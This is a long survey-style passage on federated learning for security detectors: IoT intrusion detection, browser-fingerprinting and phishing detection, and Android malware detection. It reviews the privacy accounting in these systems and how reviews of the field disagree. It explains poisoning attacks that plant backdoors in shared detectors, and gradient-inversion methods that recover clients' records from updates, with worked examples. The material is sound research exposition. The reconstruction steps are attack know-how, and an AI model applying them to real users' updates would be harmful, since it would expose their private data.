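The obvious defence is for the server to compare the updates and discard the unusual ones. One method, Auror, sorts them into two groups and discards the smaller. Nguyen and colleagues tested a general version of this idea with 100 homes, 25 of which sent poisoned updates. When the attack traffic was 30% of the normal traffic, the server detected and removed the poisoned updates. When the hacker reduced it to 20%, the poisoned updates were similar enough to the others to pass, and after three rounds the backdoor worked every time.

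Even this partial defence requires the server to have each home's update, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Suppose nine gateways each send an increase of 0.1 for a parameter and a tenth sends −2. The server could drop the −2 if it received all ten numbers, but secure aggregation gives it only the total, −1.1, which may look wrong but does not show which gateway's number to remove.

Some inspection methods are worse for privacy than plain averaging. Krum, another well-known defence, selects the update closest to its neighbours and uses it alone as the new shared model, so one household's model goes out to everybody. Inspection can also penalise honest homes, since a family with unusual habits produces an unusual update. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that differences between clients' data weaken both differential privacy and the aggregation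 methods meant to resist poisoning.

Several proposals try to give the server some protection against sabotage without showing it individual updates.

The gateway can find and remove suspicious records before it trains, so no additional data has to leave the home. Nguyen and colleagues recommend research on this approach and on detectors sensitive enough to notice small amounts of injected traffic. Filtering at the gateway works well with secure aggregation and against attacks that come from a hacked device, such as a kettle. It fails if the attacker controls the gateway, which is easy in the attacker's own home.

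A client can use a cryptographic proof to show that a hidden number in its update lies within a set range, without revealing the number. This stops a single participant from dominating the average. It would do little against the 2020 attack, whose poisoned updates were about as large as honest ones.

Differential privacy, applied through clipping and noise, limits how far any one client can move the model, which should also limit an attacker. The limit loosens quickly when attackers cooperate. With ε = 1 for each client, 25 clients acting together can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e²⁵, about 72 billion. Nguyen and colleagues tried clipping and noise on the same 100 homes. The backdoor still worked every time after four rounds, provided the attack traffic was at least 20% of the normal traffic. At the highest noise level, the detector also mistook 5.8% of normal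 traffic for attacks. In DÏoT's home test, a false-alarm rate of 0.67% meant eight false alarms a day.

That noise was also too weak to give much privacy. Clipping capped each update at a length of 2, so one home could move the average of 100 homes by up to 0.02, while the strongest noise had a typical size of 0.0075. By standard accounting, this gives an ε above 10 after a single round (for a δ of 1 in 100,000). Reasonable protection for 100 homes would therefore require more noise, which would reduce the detector's accuracy further.

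A program running in secure hardware (a trusted execution environment) could compare individual updates, discard the suspicious ones and release only the average. It could not recognise poisoned updates any better than an ordinary server, so poisoning with 20% attack traffic would still get past a filter like the one Nguyen and colleagues tested.

The server could receive the sum of the model updates from each group of, say, ten homes, and discard any group whose sum looks wrong. Each home's update would then be hidden among ten instead of thousands, and discarding a group may also discard the updates of nine honest homes.

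### What the reviews looked at

DÏoT was one of the earliest of many such systems. Several teams have since reviewed the field, and their methods affect what they could find. Hernández-Ramos, Karopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Intrusion Detection based on Federated Learning*, analysed 104 works, while the eight earlier reviews they compared it with had each covered between 4 and 22. Kale, Jadhav and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Intrusion Detection*, searched five databases, and two reviewers screened the results. Shalabi, Khedr and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, covered only systems that add some protection to federated learning. Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez (2026), in *Balancing the trilemma*, focused on machinery and infrastructure, such as factories and power grids.

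| Review | Papers | Period | What the selection favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Ramos and colleagues | 104 analysed | 2018 to 2022 | Any federated detector of intrusions, attacks or malware |
| Kale and colleagues | 148 found, 78 kept | January 2019 to March 2024 | Intrusion detectors with experimental detail |
| Shalabi and colleagues | 131 found, 32 kept | 2016 to June 2022 | Journal papers that add privacy protection and test it |
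| Pinto and colleagues | 744 search results before removal of duplicates | 2023 to 2025 | Journal papers on physical systems that mention privacy |

Bunko, Johnstone and colleagues (2026) present *A survey of privacy-preserving federated learning for intrusion detection systems* as the first review to focus on the privacy protections that such detectors add. They found that most of the research concentrates only on keeping data local and that few systems add further protection, although attackers can still infer private data from the shared models. DÏoT also relies on data locality alone.

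The number of systems that add noise, encryption or secure aggregation is harder to establish. Kale and colleagues recorded the privacy technique of each study but do not report how many used each one. Shalabi and colleagues name three common techniques: differential privacy, secure multiparty computation (the family of protocols that includes secure aggregation) and homomorphic encryption (which lets a server add up numbers while they remain encrypted). In their view, differential privacy is the most used in intrusion detection, but they give no count. The share of protected systems among the 131 also cannot be calculated from their 32 papers, because the same filters removed conference papers, reviews and incomplete texts.

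Neither review counts how many teams attacked their own systems to measure leakage. Shalabi and colleagues came closest by excluding papers whose experiments did not test privacy, but a paper could meet that criterion with anything from a real attack to a check that noise was present.

### Where the reviews disagree

Kale and colleagues report that differential privacy, secure multiparty computation and blockchains have become more popular in these detectors. A blockchain is a shared record that no single party can alter. It can show who submitted an update, but does not by itself hide what the update contains. *Intelligent defense at the edge*, a survey of detectors for small devices, includes a diagram of the usual workflow in which updates are sent to the server under differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, as if these were routine. This is hard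 to reconcile with the findings of Bunko and colleagues.

The surveys' findings conflict less than they seem to. A technique can become more popular and still be rare, and a diagram that combines the best ideas from many papers may not describe any one of them. Pinto and colleagues searched for the words "privacy preserving", so they will also have found more protection than is typical of the field. Bunko and colleagues asked specifically what each system adds beyond keeping data local, so their answer deserves the most weight on this point.

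The review by Kale and colleagues deserves less trust. Its results section refers to 70 papers instead of 78. Its quality checklist comes from medical research and includes a question about whether patients were followed up for long enough. The checklist has seven questions worth at most one point each, so no study can reach the eight points required to count as high quality.

The reviews also use the word "privacy" differently. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues write in their introduction that federated learning works "while end users' privacy is well preserved", but later list privacy among the open challenges. *Towards Adapting Federated & Quantum Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Chaudhary, Rajasegarar and Pokhrel, 2025) likewise describes the basic method as preserving data privacy. A table by Kale and colleagues rates the privacy of federated detectors as high because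 local data stay private. All three claims rest on data staying local. A reader who took them at face value would conclude that DÏoT protects households from its own server, which its designers never showed.

Some researchers have started to use more careful language about privacy. *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection* presents a detector for connected medical equipment. Its title claims only that the data stay local, and the paper acknowledges that shared updates can still leak information.

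### What the accuracy figures can show

Most of these detectors have never run in a real network of participants. Researchers usually take a public dataset, split it up and treat each part as a client. The datasets that Kale and colleagues list include NSL-KDD, ToN_IoT, Bot-IoT and MQTTset. NSL-KDD has 125,973 training records and is a cleaned version of a 1999 competition dataset built from simulated military network traffic. The list also includes a set of handwritten digits and one of human movements, neither of which contains intrusions. Pinto and colleagues count the shortage of physical testbeds among the field's main gaps.

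How researchers divide the data among clients matters a great deal. A random split gives every client a similar mix of data, which is the easiest case for averaging. According to *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, a review of industrial detectors, most studies still assume that all clients have similar data, which rarely holds in practice. Newer studies deliberately make the split uneven by drawing each client's share from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one setting that controls how uneven the shares are. At 0.1, one client may hold almost nothing but normal traffic while another has most examples of one attack. At 1.0, the differences are much milder.

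Uneven data can make a detector miss most attacks with little effect on its overall accuracy. The industrial review cites a test with hacked devices in which plain federated averaging correctly classified 94.44% of harmless traffic but only 23.22% of attacks. If 98 of every 100 records are harmless, such a detector is 93% accurate overall. Kale and colleagues cite accuracy above 93% as a sign of high performance. That figure means little without the share of attacks detected and the number of false alarms, both of which DÏoT's designers did report.

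Better averaging methods can recover much of the loss. The industrial review mentions a group of methods that improved accuracy on rare attacks by up to 71% over the standard ones and added about five seconds per round. Another approach gives each client a model adjusted to its own data. On types of attack absent from the training data, it reached an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) above 98%, compared with about 50% for the standard methods.

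None of these numbers measures privacy. A detector can find every attack and still send out updates that reveal when a family is at home. Comparing a federated model with one trained on pooled data shows, at most, how much accuracy is lost by keeping records local. For DÏoT, this loss was between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. The comparison does not show the effects of adding actual privacy protection, which Pinto and colleagues describe as a three-way trade-off between accuracy, communication and privacy. Noise can hide the faint irregularities that a detector must find, and encryption slows down systems that have to react at once.

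Kale and colleagues mention one experiment on industrial devices in which a detector trained with differential privacy did about as well as one trained without it. They do not give the ε used, so the protection may have been negligible. The number of clients matters just as much. Melis and colleagues estimated that hiding a whole participant takes thousands of clients, but DÏoT's designers simulated at most 15.

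## Detecting trackers, phishing and malware on people's own devices

DÏoT kept household traffic in the home but added no further protection. In *FP-Fed*, Annamalai, Bilogrevic and De Cristofaro (2024) added differential privacy to a detector that runs in the browser and measured how much this reduced detection. FP-Fed looks for browser fingerprinting, in which a script on a web page identifies a visitor by the technical traits of her browser, such as screen size, graphics hardware and fonts. In an early experiment by Peter Eckersley, 83.6% of browsing sessions had a unique combination of traits. Unlike a cookie, a fingerprint leaves nothing on the device for the user to delete, and it can work in private browsing mode and last for months.

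### How FP-Fed learns to spot a tracker

A script can find out which fonts a device has by drawing the same word in many fonts and measuring its width each time. If a font is missing, the browser uses a default one, and the word has the default font's width. FP-Fed therefore monitors what scripts do and ignores their source code, which trackers can easily disguise. The browser counts how often a script calls each of 684 browser functions and records 830 further details, such as whether the script fills a drawing with a colour gradient.

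These 1,514 features are themselves private. Annamalai and colleagues give the example of a health service page about HIV treatment. If that page loads a script with an unusual combination of calls, anyone who holds the features can tell that the user visited it.

The browser uses fixed rules from earlier research to label each script. A script counts as a tracker if it sets more than 20 different fonts and measures text more than 20 times. Similar rules cover drawings, audio and WebRTC, the browser's system for direct connections. These rules rarely mislabel a harmless script, but they miss trackers that work in other ways.

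Training then adds noise at two points:

1. Participants send the server the average and variance of each feature over their own scripts. The server combines these figures, adds noise and returns them, so that every browser can put its features on the same scale.
2. In each round, the server picks about 100 participants at random. Each trains a logistic regression model on its own scripts, clips the change to a fixed size and sends it back. The server averages the changes and adds noise before anyone else receives the model.

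The stated ε covers both stages and everything one participant contributed. But this is central differential privacy, so the server receives each person's feature averages and updates without noise. Annamalai and colleagues consider it reasonable to trust the server with updates instead of raw data, and they left local noise and secure aggregation to later work. They also suggest retraining about once a month to keep up with new trackers. By simple addition, twelve runs at ε = 1 give a yearly ε of 12, above the range that *How to DP-fy ML* calls reasonable.

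### What the noise cost

For the test, a crawler (a program that visits web pages automatically) loaded the home pages of 18,300 popular websites and collected 181,633 scripts. The rule marked 752 of them, or 0.41%, as trackers. The researchers then simulated participants who each drew websites from this collection in proportion to the sites' popularity.

Accuracy means little when trackers are this rare, so Annamalai and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of trackers caught, across all possible alarm thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.004.

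| Participants | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

A model trained on all the scripts in one place scored 0.97, and participants who trained alone averaged 0.78. Federation on its own therefore barely lowered the score, and the noise caused nearly all of the drop. With 10,000 participants and ε = 1, the shared model did worse than models trained alone. Most errors were missed trackers. The dip from 0.86 to 0.85 in the bottom row is within the random variation between runs.

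With a larger pool, less noise gives the same ε, even though only about 100 people train in each round. Each person's chance of being in a given round is 1% in a pool of 10,000 and 0.01% in a pool of a million, so somebody who studies the model is less sure that a particular person took part. This requires truly random selection, which is hard to arrange when devices connect and drop out unpredictably.

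Dropping features also helped, because the server adds noise to the average of every feature, even those that carry little information. A set of 149 features, with only 23 of the 830 detailed ones, did about as well as the full set at ε = 1, and it means less work for the browser.

The same rule labelled the training and test data, so the 0.97 score measures only agreement with that rule. A learned detector is useful because it can catch trackers the rule misses, as an earlier detector trained on pooled data did when it found 26% more. In this test, any such catch would count as a false alarm.

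### Real browsing sessions

Crawlers also miss many of the fingerprinting scripts that people encounter. Annamalai and colleagues found 220 such scripts when they visited about 300 popular websites by hand, logging in and accepting cookies, while a basic crawler found 54.

*Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) repeated the comparison with 30 paid volunteers, who each visited 100 assigned websites. Their browsers recorded fingerprinting on 471 websites, and a crawler visiting the same pages missed 211 of them (45%). Some scripts start only after a login, a click on a cookie banner or a check that the visitor is human. The volunteers sent their features straight to the researchers, so only the later training was federated, and it was again simulated, with a million participants.

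This time the model was trained first on the crawl, which needed no noise because the data were public, and then on the volunteers' scripts. At ε = 1 it scored 0.98 and raised an average of 3.4 false alarms on 16,193 test scripts, 139 of which were trackers. A model trained on the crawl alone scored 0.96 and raised 7.0. Both scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between repetitions, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The score was also 0.98 at ε = 5 and ε = 10. The noise probably had little effect because the model had already learned most of what it needed from the public data.

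### A phishing filter without noise

Phishing detectors use even more sensitive data, the web addresses people visit. An address can contain a search term, an account number or a name, and one of the fake addresses in a public phishing dataset includes somebody's e-mail address. Mozilla.ai, which Mozilla owns, published fed-phish-guard, a federated phishing classifier that it describes in *Federate Phishing Detection*. The model reads an address character by character, so it can learn tricks such as replacing the last letter of "paypal" with the digit 1. It has about 568,000 parameters, which makes it small enough for a phone.

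Mozilla.ai's announcement and its instructions for the app, *Federated Phishing URL Detection*, describe plain federated averaging. Neither mentions noise or secure aggregation, so the server receives each client's weights as they are. The instructions call this "privacy-preserving", but the protection they describe is data locality, which Bunko and colleagues found most federated intrusion detectors also rely on.

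The app runs on Flower, a widely used toolkit for federated learning. Flower Labs' documentation lists differential privacy as separate strategies beside plain averaging, so a developer has to choose it. Flower Labs also maintains its own version of the app, *Federated Phishing URL Detection with Flower and PyTorch*. In that version, the clients clip their gradients, which keeps training stable but gives no differential privacy without noise. They also send the server their loss and accuracy along with the weights. The sample command for real devices includes an option named "insecure". Mozilla.ai gives the same command in its instructions and suggests setting up encrypted connections afterwards.

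In Mozilla.ai's simulation, ten clients with about 83,000 addresses each trained a shared model for three rounds. It was 95.2% accurate, compared with 98.4% for a model trained on the pooled addresses, so it made about three times as many errors. The comparison is uneven because the pooled model went through the data 20 times, whereas each client went through its share three times. The shared model might catch up with more rounds.

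The simulation also gave every client a similar random mix of web addresses. Flower Labs made its version harder with *fed phishing urls*, a dataset that divides public addresses among 100 simulated clients of very different sizes. Some clients hold mostly phishing addresses and others almost none.

### Malware on Android phones

The apps on a phone can reveal a person's health, religion or love life, so a malware detector that uploads a list of them creates a privacy problem. *Less is More* (Gálvez, Moonsamy and Diaz, 2020) presented LiM, an early attempt to avoid this, in which phones share six numbers instead of a whole model.

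The provider trains six ordinary classifiers on apps that it has already labelled and sends them to every phone. Each classifier uses the app's manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The phone runs all six on its own apps and works out how much weight to give each classifier's output. It sends only these weights to the server, which averages them across phones, averages the result with its own weights and sends it back to the phones.

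The phone has to set the weights without labels showing which of its apps are malicious. The method assumes that the correct labels are an unknown weighted mix of the six opinions, then chooses the labels that beat a baseline classifier by the widest margin under the least favourable mix. Copying the baseline's labels would give a margin of zero under every mix, so if the assumption is true, the chosen labels can't be worse than the baseline's. This technique is called safe semi-supervised learning. It is semi-supervised because it uses labelled data from the provider and unlabelled data from the phones.

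The assumption fails for malware that none of the six classifiers recognises, because combining six wrong answers can't give the right one. Phones in LiM can change how much each classifier counts, but they can't train the classifiers to recognise a new kind of malware. The provider has to do that by retraining them, a step that Gálvez and colleagues left out of their experiments.

LiM was tested in a simulation of 200 phones over 50 rounds, using 25,000 clean and 25,000 malicious apps. On the server, it reached an F1 score of 94% to 96%, about the same as a version trained on pooled data. On the phones, the best score was 73.7%. Much of this gap arises because malware is rare on any one phone. If a phone has two malicious apps and the detector catches both but also flags one clean app, its F1 score drops to 80%.

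The safety guarantee often did not hold on the phones either. Across the 18 combinations of baseline and feature set, LiM's average F1 score was higher than the baseline's in eight and lower in nine, sometimes only by a fraction of a point. One random forest, a standard classifier that the provider had trained without using anything from the other phones, scored 72.2%.

LiM relies on sending very little data to protect privacy, and adds no noise. Gálvez and colleagues tested this with an attack by an honest-but-curious server, which computed the weights each app in the collection would produce alone and looked for an exact match with the change in a phone's weights. It found none. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because an attacker could also look for approximate matches or combine many rounds. Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge one remaining leak, which is that unchanged weights reveal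 that a phone's owner has installed nothing new, and suggest differential privacy as a remedy.

An attacker can also do little to sabotage the model, because each phone sends only six numbers and the server's own weights count for half. When Gálvez and colleagues had half the phones send false weights, the server's score stayed the same. In one set-up, though, the honest phones' F1 score swung between 40% and 60% from round to round.

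### Newer malware detectors

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Malware Detection Using Memory and Behavioral Features* (Odeh, Alhaj Hassan and Abu Taleb, 2026) combines the protections that LiM lacks. Its clients are organisations that look for malware in computer memory and program behaviour. Each client clips its full model update and adds noise before sharing it, and secure aggregation hides the update in a sum. The reported accuracy is about 99.96%, comparable to training on pooled data and in some cases better.

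How much this shows about privacy depends on ε. Odeh and colleagues also offer optional defences against poisoned updates, such as taking the median or using a method like Krum. These defences inspect individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation.

Test results also depend on how much malware the data contain. *Consensus-Constrained Dual-Federated Optimization with Client-Side Dynamic Weighting* (November 2026) describes simulations on three public collections of Android apps. In one of them, Drebin, 5,560 of 15,036 apps (37%) are malicious. Even LiM's simulation, in which one new app in ten was malicious, probably had a far higher share of malware than an ordinary phone. Where malware is rare, a false-alarm rate that looks small on Drebin could mean that most alarms are false.

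*Don't Trust Us* (2026), a paper about a different privacy design for Android, argues that federated learning is not always practical because it needs a complex server system and has to cope with phones that are offline, slow or short of bandwidth.

### Who supplies the right answer

Labels for trackers, fake addresses and malicious apps are hard to collect from users, because users often cannot recognise these threats reliably. A phone keyboard gets its labels automatically, since the next word the user types is the correct answer, and a spam filter gets some from people who mark messages.

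The provider could label samples itself if devices uploaded them. Some malware detectors do upload suspicious apps for labeling, but the provider then learns what the user has installed. To keep the data local, the device must receive the labels or a way to produce them.

FP-Fed sends devices a labelling rule, which takes few resources and protects privacy. But the rule makes the same mistakes on every device, so averaging can't remove them, while random mistakes by individual users would partly cancel out. LiM sends trained classifiers and lets the phone adjust their weights. DÏoT avoids labels by treating a device's traffic as normal, an assumption that Nguyen and colleagues exploited in their poisoning attack. The phishing apps don't show how devices would get labels in practice. Their simulated clients receive addresses that public lists have already labelled, and in a real deployment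 the operator has to prepare a dataset for each client.

### Why noise costs most on rare events

Suppose 1,000 browsers train in one round. The server clips each update to a maximum length of 1 and adds noise with a typical size of 10 to the total, which gives an ε of about 0.5 for the round (for a δ of 1 in 100,000). Half the browsers have encountered a common harmless pattern, and four have encountered a new tracking technique. Each browser raises the parameter for each pattern it has encountered by 0.5.

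| | Common pattern | New tracking trick |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers that met it | 500 | 4 |
| True total | 250 | 2 |
| Typical noise | 10 | 10 |
| Noise compared with the total | 4% | 500% |

The model learns the common pattern almost perfectly, but the noise hides the new trick. Averaging doesn't help, because it divides both the total and the noise by 1,000. More rounds don't help much, because each round then needs more noise to keep the overall ε fixed. More participants do help. With 100,000 browsers, 400 would have met the trick, and their total of 200 would be 20 times the noise.

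Giving the rare class more weight in training, as Flower Labs' phishing app does, makes the four browsers' updates larger, but clipping then cuts them back to the same limit.

Privacy and detection conflict most directly when only one person has encountered a new tracker. A strict guarantee that hides that person's whole contribution also prevents the model from learning about the tracker from them. FP-Fed's simulation tested an easier case, because its one million participants shared 602 fingerprinting scripts for training, and a script on a popular website could appear on many devices.

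Developers can partly avoid the problem by taking rare examples from public sources, as Annamalai and colleagues did when they trained first on crawled data. This works best for phishing pages and malware, which security companies can collect without monitoring anyone. It works less well for trackers that appear only after a login, which are among those the crawler missed.

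## Recovering records from the updates devices send

Mozilla.ai's phishing filter and DÏoT both send each client's update to the server without noise or secure aggregation, so an honest-but-curious server can inspect each one. Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training records from a gradient or update. It is possible because the gradient of a neural network layer contains that layer's input, multiplied by a number that the server can often remove.

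### Dividing one gradient by another

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by its own weight, adds up the results and then adds one more parameter, its bias. For a record with the values x₁, x₂ and x₃, the neuron's score is

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let δ be the error signal, the rate at which the error grows as the score grows. Raising w₁ slightly raises the score by x₁ times as much, so the error changes at the rate δ × x₁. Raising b raises the score by the same amount, so the error changes at the rate δ. The gradients are therefore

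gradient of wⱼ = δ × xⱼ, gradient of b = δ

Dividing the first by the second cancels δ and leaves xⱼ.

Suppose an intrusion detector trains on one network connection with 3 failed logins, a delay of 0.2 seconds and 7 kilobytes of data, so the record is (3, 0.2, 7). If the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradients are (1.5, 0.1, 3.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and 3.5 / 0.5 = 7, which is the record. The server doesn't need to know the label or guess anything.

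If the client trains on a second connection, (1, 0.6, 3), in the same step with the same error signal, the gradients of the two records add together.

| | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 1.5, 0.1, 3.5 | 0.5 | 3, 0.2, 7 |
| Second record | 0.5, 0.3, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.6, 3 |
| Both together | 2, 0.4, 5 | 1 | 2, 0.4, 5 |

The server receives only the bottom row, whose ratio is the average of the two connections and matches neither. Training usually divides the sum by the number of records, but this shrinks both gradients equally, so the ratio doesn't change. With 100 records in the batch, the average would reveal very little about any one of them.

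A batch hides some records better than others, though. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, prove that the ratio is always a mix of the batch's records, each weighted by its share of the total error signal. Records that the model already classifies well have small error signals. If 20 ordinary connections have a signal of 0.01 each, and one unusual but harmless connection that the model wrongly flags has a signal of 0.5, the unusual one makes up 71% of the mix. So a household's most unusual activity can be the least well hidden.

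FP-Fed, which detects browser fingerprinting, uses a logistic regression model, equivalent to one fully connected neuron. If a participant held a single script and took a single training step, the server could recover all the script's features by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, assuming the model has the usual bias term. Clipping would not prevent this, because it multiplies both gradients by the same factor.

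### Guessing a record and checking the guess

Many networks don't begin with a fully connected layer. Image models usually start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture, and in those models the division returns only the processed numbers that reach a later layer. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han published *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, an attack that does not depend on one kind of layer. The server already has the model, because it sent the model out, so it can test guesses:

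1. It starts with a random record and a random label.
2. It computes the gradient that this guess would produce.
3. It measures how far that gradient is from the one the client sent.
4. It changes the guess slightly so that the distance shrinks, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the two gradients match.

In symbols, if g is the client's gradient and L is the error, the server looks for the record x′ and label y′ that minimise

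‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²

The toy spam filter from the first section shows that a server may need little information to recover a record. At w = 0.5 the client sent a gradient of 4. If the message was harmless, the gradient is the number of links squared, so there were two links. If the message was spam, three links give a gradient of 3 and four links give 8, so no whole number of links gives 4. The server can conclude that the user had a harmless message with two links.

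Later attacks made the label easier to find. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) explain how in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*. In a standard classifier, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus 1 for the true class and the predicted probability for every other class, so only the true class has a negative gradient. If a malware detector gives a malicious app a 30% chance of being malicious, the gradient is −0.7 for "malicious" and +0.7 for "benign", so the attacker can read the label from the sign. When a batch contains several records, the attacker can still estimate how many belong to each class.

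The 2019 attack worked on small, shallow networks. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues improved it by comparing the directions of the two gradients instead of their sizes and by favouring smooth pictures, since neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be similar. Other attacks search only among pictures that a generative model can produce, which gives sharper results, but the detail may come from the generator. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the trained generator in one such attack with an untrained one, the attack recovered nothing.

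### Separating the records in a batch

Guessing the records gives approximate copies, with no assurance that they are right. SPEAR, which Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues published in 2024, can recover every record in a batch exactly. It uses a side effect of ReLU, a common step that replaces a neuron's negative scores with zero. When a record's score at a neuron is negative, no error signal passes back to that neuron, so the record adds nothing to the neuron's gradient.

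If only the first of the two connections above activates a neuron, that neuron's ratio is exactly (3, 0.2, 7). With 20 records this almost never happens, because each record activates about half the neurons, and the chance that exactly one of the 20 activates a given neuron is about 1 in 52,000. SPEAR therefore combines many neurons. The layer's gradient is a table equal to the error signals multiplied by the records, and it can be split into two such factors in infinitely many ways. The server can recognise the correct split because about half of its error signals are zero, while a wrong split has hardly any zeros. The server then uses the bias gradient to find the scale, as in the simple division.

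SPEAR finds the split by picking random groups of neurons and hoping that one record was inactive in all of them. The number of tries grows exponentially with the batch, and at 24 records the running time is already prohibitive. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with a method from signal processing that searches directly for combinations with many zeros. Its designers tested it on small colour photographs, counting a batch as recovered only when the copies were practically identical to the originals:

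| Neurons in the layer | Records in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A different search routine raised the last figure to 77%. In every case, recovery dropped sharply above some batch size, and that threshold rose with the number of neurons.

The method works only if the layer is fully connected and followed by ReLU, and the server has that client's own gradient. The batch can't contain more records than the layer has neurons or than a record has values. In practice, the layer needs at least ten times as many neurons as the batch has records. No record can be an exact weighted sum of the others. The layer must also be the first in the network, because from a deeper layer the server recovers only that layer's exact inputs and has to estimate the records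 from them.

### Whether the attacks work in practice

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *SoK*, a review with experiments presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They studied an honest-but-curious server that tries to rebuild images from clients' updates, and varied how the client trains, which model it trains and what it does to the update before sending it.

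Most earlier attacks assumed that a client puts all its data in one batch and takes one step. Du and colleagues gave clients four or eight small photographs and let them take more steps. They scored the recovered copies on a scale where 0 means two images look identical and anything above 0.1 means the original is unrecognisable. For four photographs, the standard attack's score rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. Splitting the data into more batches had a similar effect, even when the attacker knew the batch size.

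Attacks worked on batches of fewer than 30 images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels but worked poorly on larger batches or images. Recovered copies of clock photographs showed the outline of the clock but not the time, and writing in other pictures disappeared. Du and colleagues also ran attacks throughout the training of nine image models, and the attacks succeeded only in the early rounds. For one model, the copies revealed nothing useful after about 15 of 100 rounds.

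They also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch gives the same gradient, so even a perfect attacker can't be sure which batch is real. This favours small detectors. FP-Fed's full model has about 1,515 parameters, while a batch of two scripts, with 1,514 features each, contains 3,028 numbers. The protection is weakened because many of those features are counts or yes-or-no answers, so the server can rule out candidate batches where those values are not whole numbers, as it did with the spam filter.

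The 2024 experiments by Zhu and colleagues more closely resembled a running system. They tried nine published attacks on 10 or 100 clients that trained on batches of 10 or 50 images for one to five passes. With 100 clients, each had about 500 images. The 2019 attack produced noise. The attack by Geiping and colleagues produced a few vaguely recognisable pictures, but only blocks of colour when each client had ten times as much data. The methods that recovered private images depended on changes to the shared model. Zhu and colleagues concluded that no existing attack could recover clients' images without breaking the protocol or making unsuitable changes to the model.

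One of their own tests fits that conclusion badly. They trained a simple fully connected network with 1,000 clients, each holding about 50 images, and an attack on the unaltered model recovered the pictures in high quality. They discounted the result, arguing that nobody would choose a network that classified only 51% of the test images correctly when two convolutional networks reached 73% and 86%. That is reasonable for photographs, but detectors often work on tables of counts and measurements, for which small fully connected networks are a normal choice. A phone or home router may also have only a few dozen records to train on.

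Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker the easiest case, a single image with a known label. Only one of five modern image models leaked a partly recognisable picture. Three models that locate objects in photographs leaked nothing under normal training. Two networks of the same size differed only in the order of some internal steps, yet the attack succeeded on one and failed on the other. Valadi and colleagues left out attackers with a trained generator and wrote that it remains open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data.

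That gap has affected a real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy regulator reviewed the pilot and concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, though it called such attacks nontrivial. The providers did not extend the project. The pilot used tables of patient records, which neither Valadi and colleagues nor the two sets of experiments by sceptics above had tested. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish regulators have since become more welcoming towards federated learning, provided that somebody assesses the specific risks.

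### Newer attacks on longer training

Several steps of local training make the attack harder because the gradient changes as the model changes. Suppose the client with the spam filter takes two steps, moving the parameter from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.18. The server sees only 0.5 and 0.18. An attacker who knows that there were two steps of size 0.05 can calculate an average gradient of 3.2. Treating this as the gradient at 0.5 suggests a message with 1.79 links, while treating it as the gradient at the halfway point, 0.34, suggests 2.17. Both round to the correct answer of 2, but in a large model with hundreds of steps the errors become serious.

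Attacks since 2023 have therefore tried to account for the model's path between the two visible ends. *NL-SME* (2025) matches the update with gradients at two states of the model, without replaying the client's training. On small colour photographs, its copies scored 4.65 decibels better than those of its predecessor, which had assumed the path was straight. A gain of ten decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) draws a curved path between the two ends and averages the gradient over seven points on it. After 100 local steps its copies scored 26.5 decibels, while those of the attack by Geiping and colleagues scored 15.0. After 250 steps the scores were 23.2 and 12.3.

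Du and colleagues had found that attacks failed within ten steps, so these results show that the number of steps alone is poor protection. The rest of the sceptics' case still stands. Ghosh and Bhattacharya attacked small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and their 100 steps were 20 passes over only five batches. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, clients had hundreds of images and usually made one pass. Having more records probably protects a client better than making more passes over the same records.

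Detectors may also be harder targets for this kind of attack because they usually have only two classes. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya reduced the number of classes in the client's data from 100 to 10, all the path-based attacks got worse. *SPEAR++*, however, does not depend on labels in this way. It also worked after longer training, in a test where the client went through 150 images 15 times in batches of 30, for a total of 75 steps. It recovered 92% of those sets, by a looser standard that accepts very good copies as well as perfect ones.

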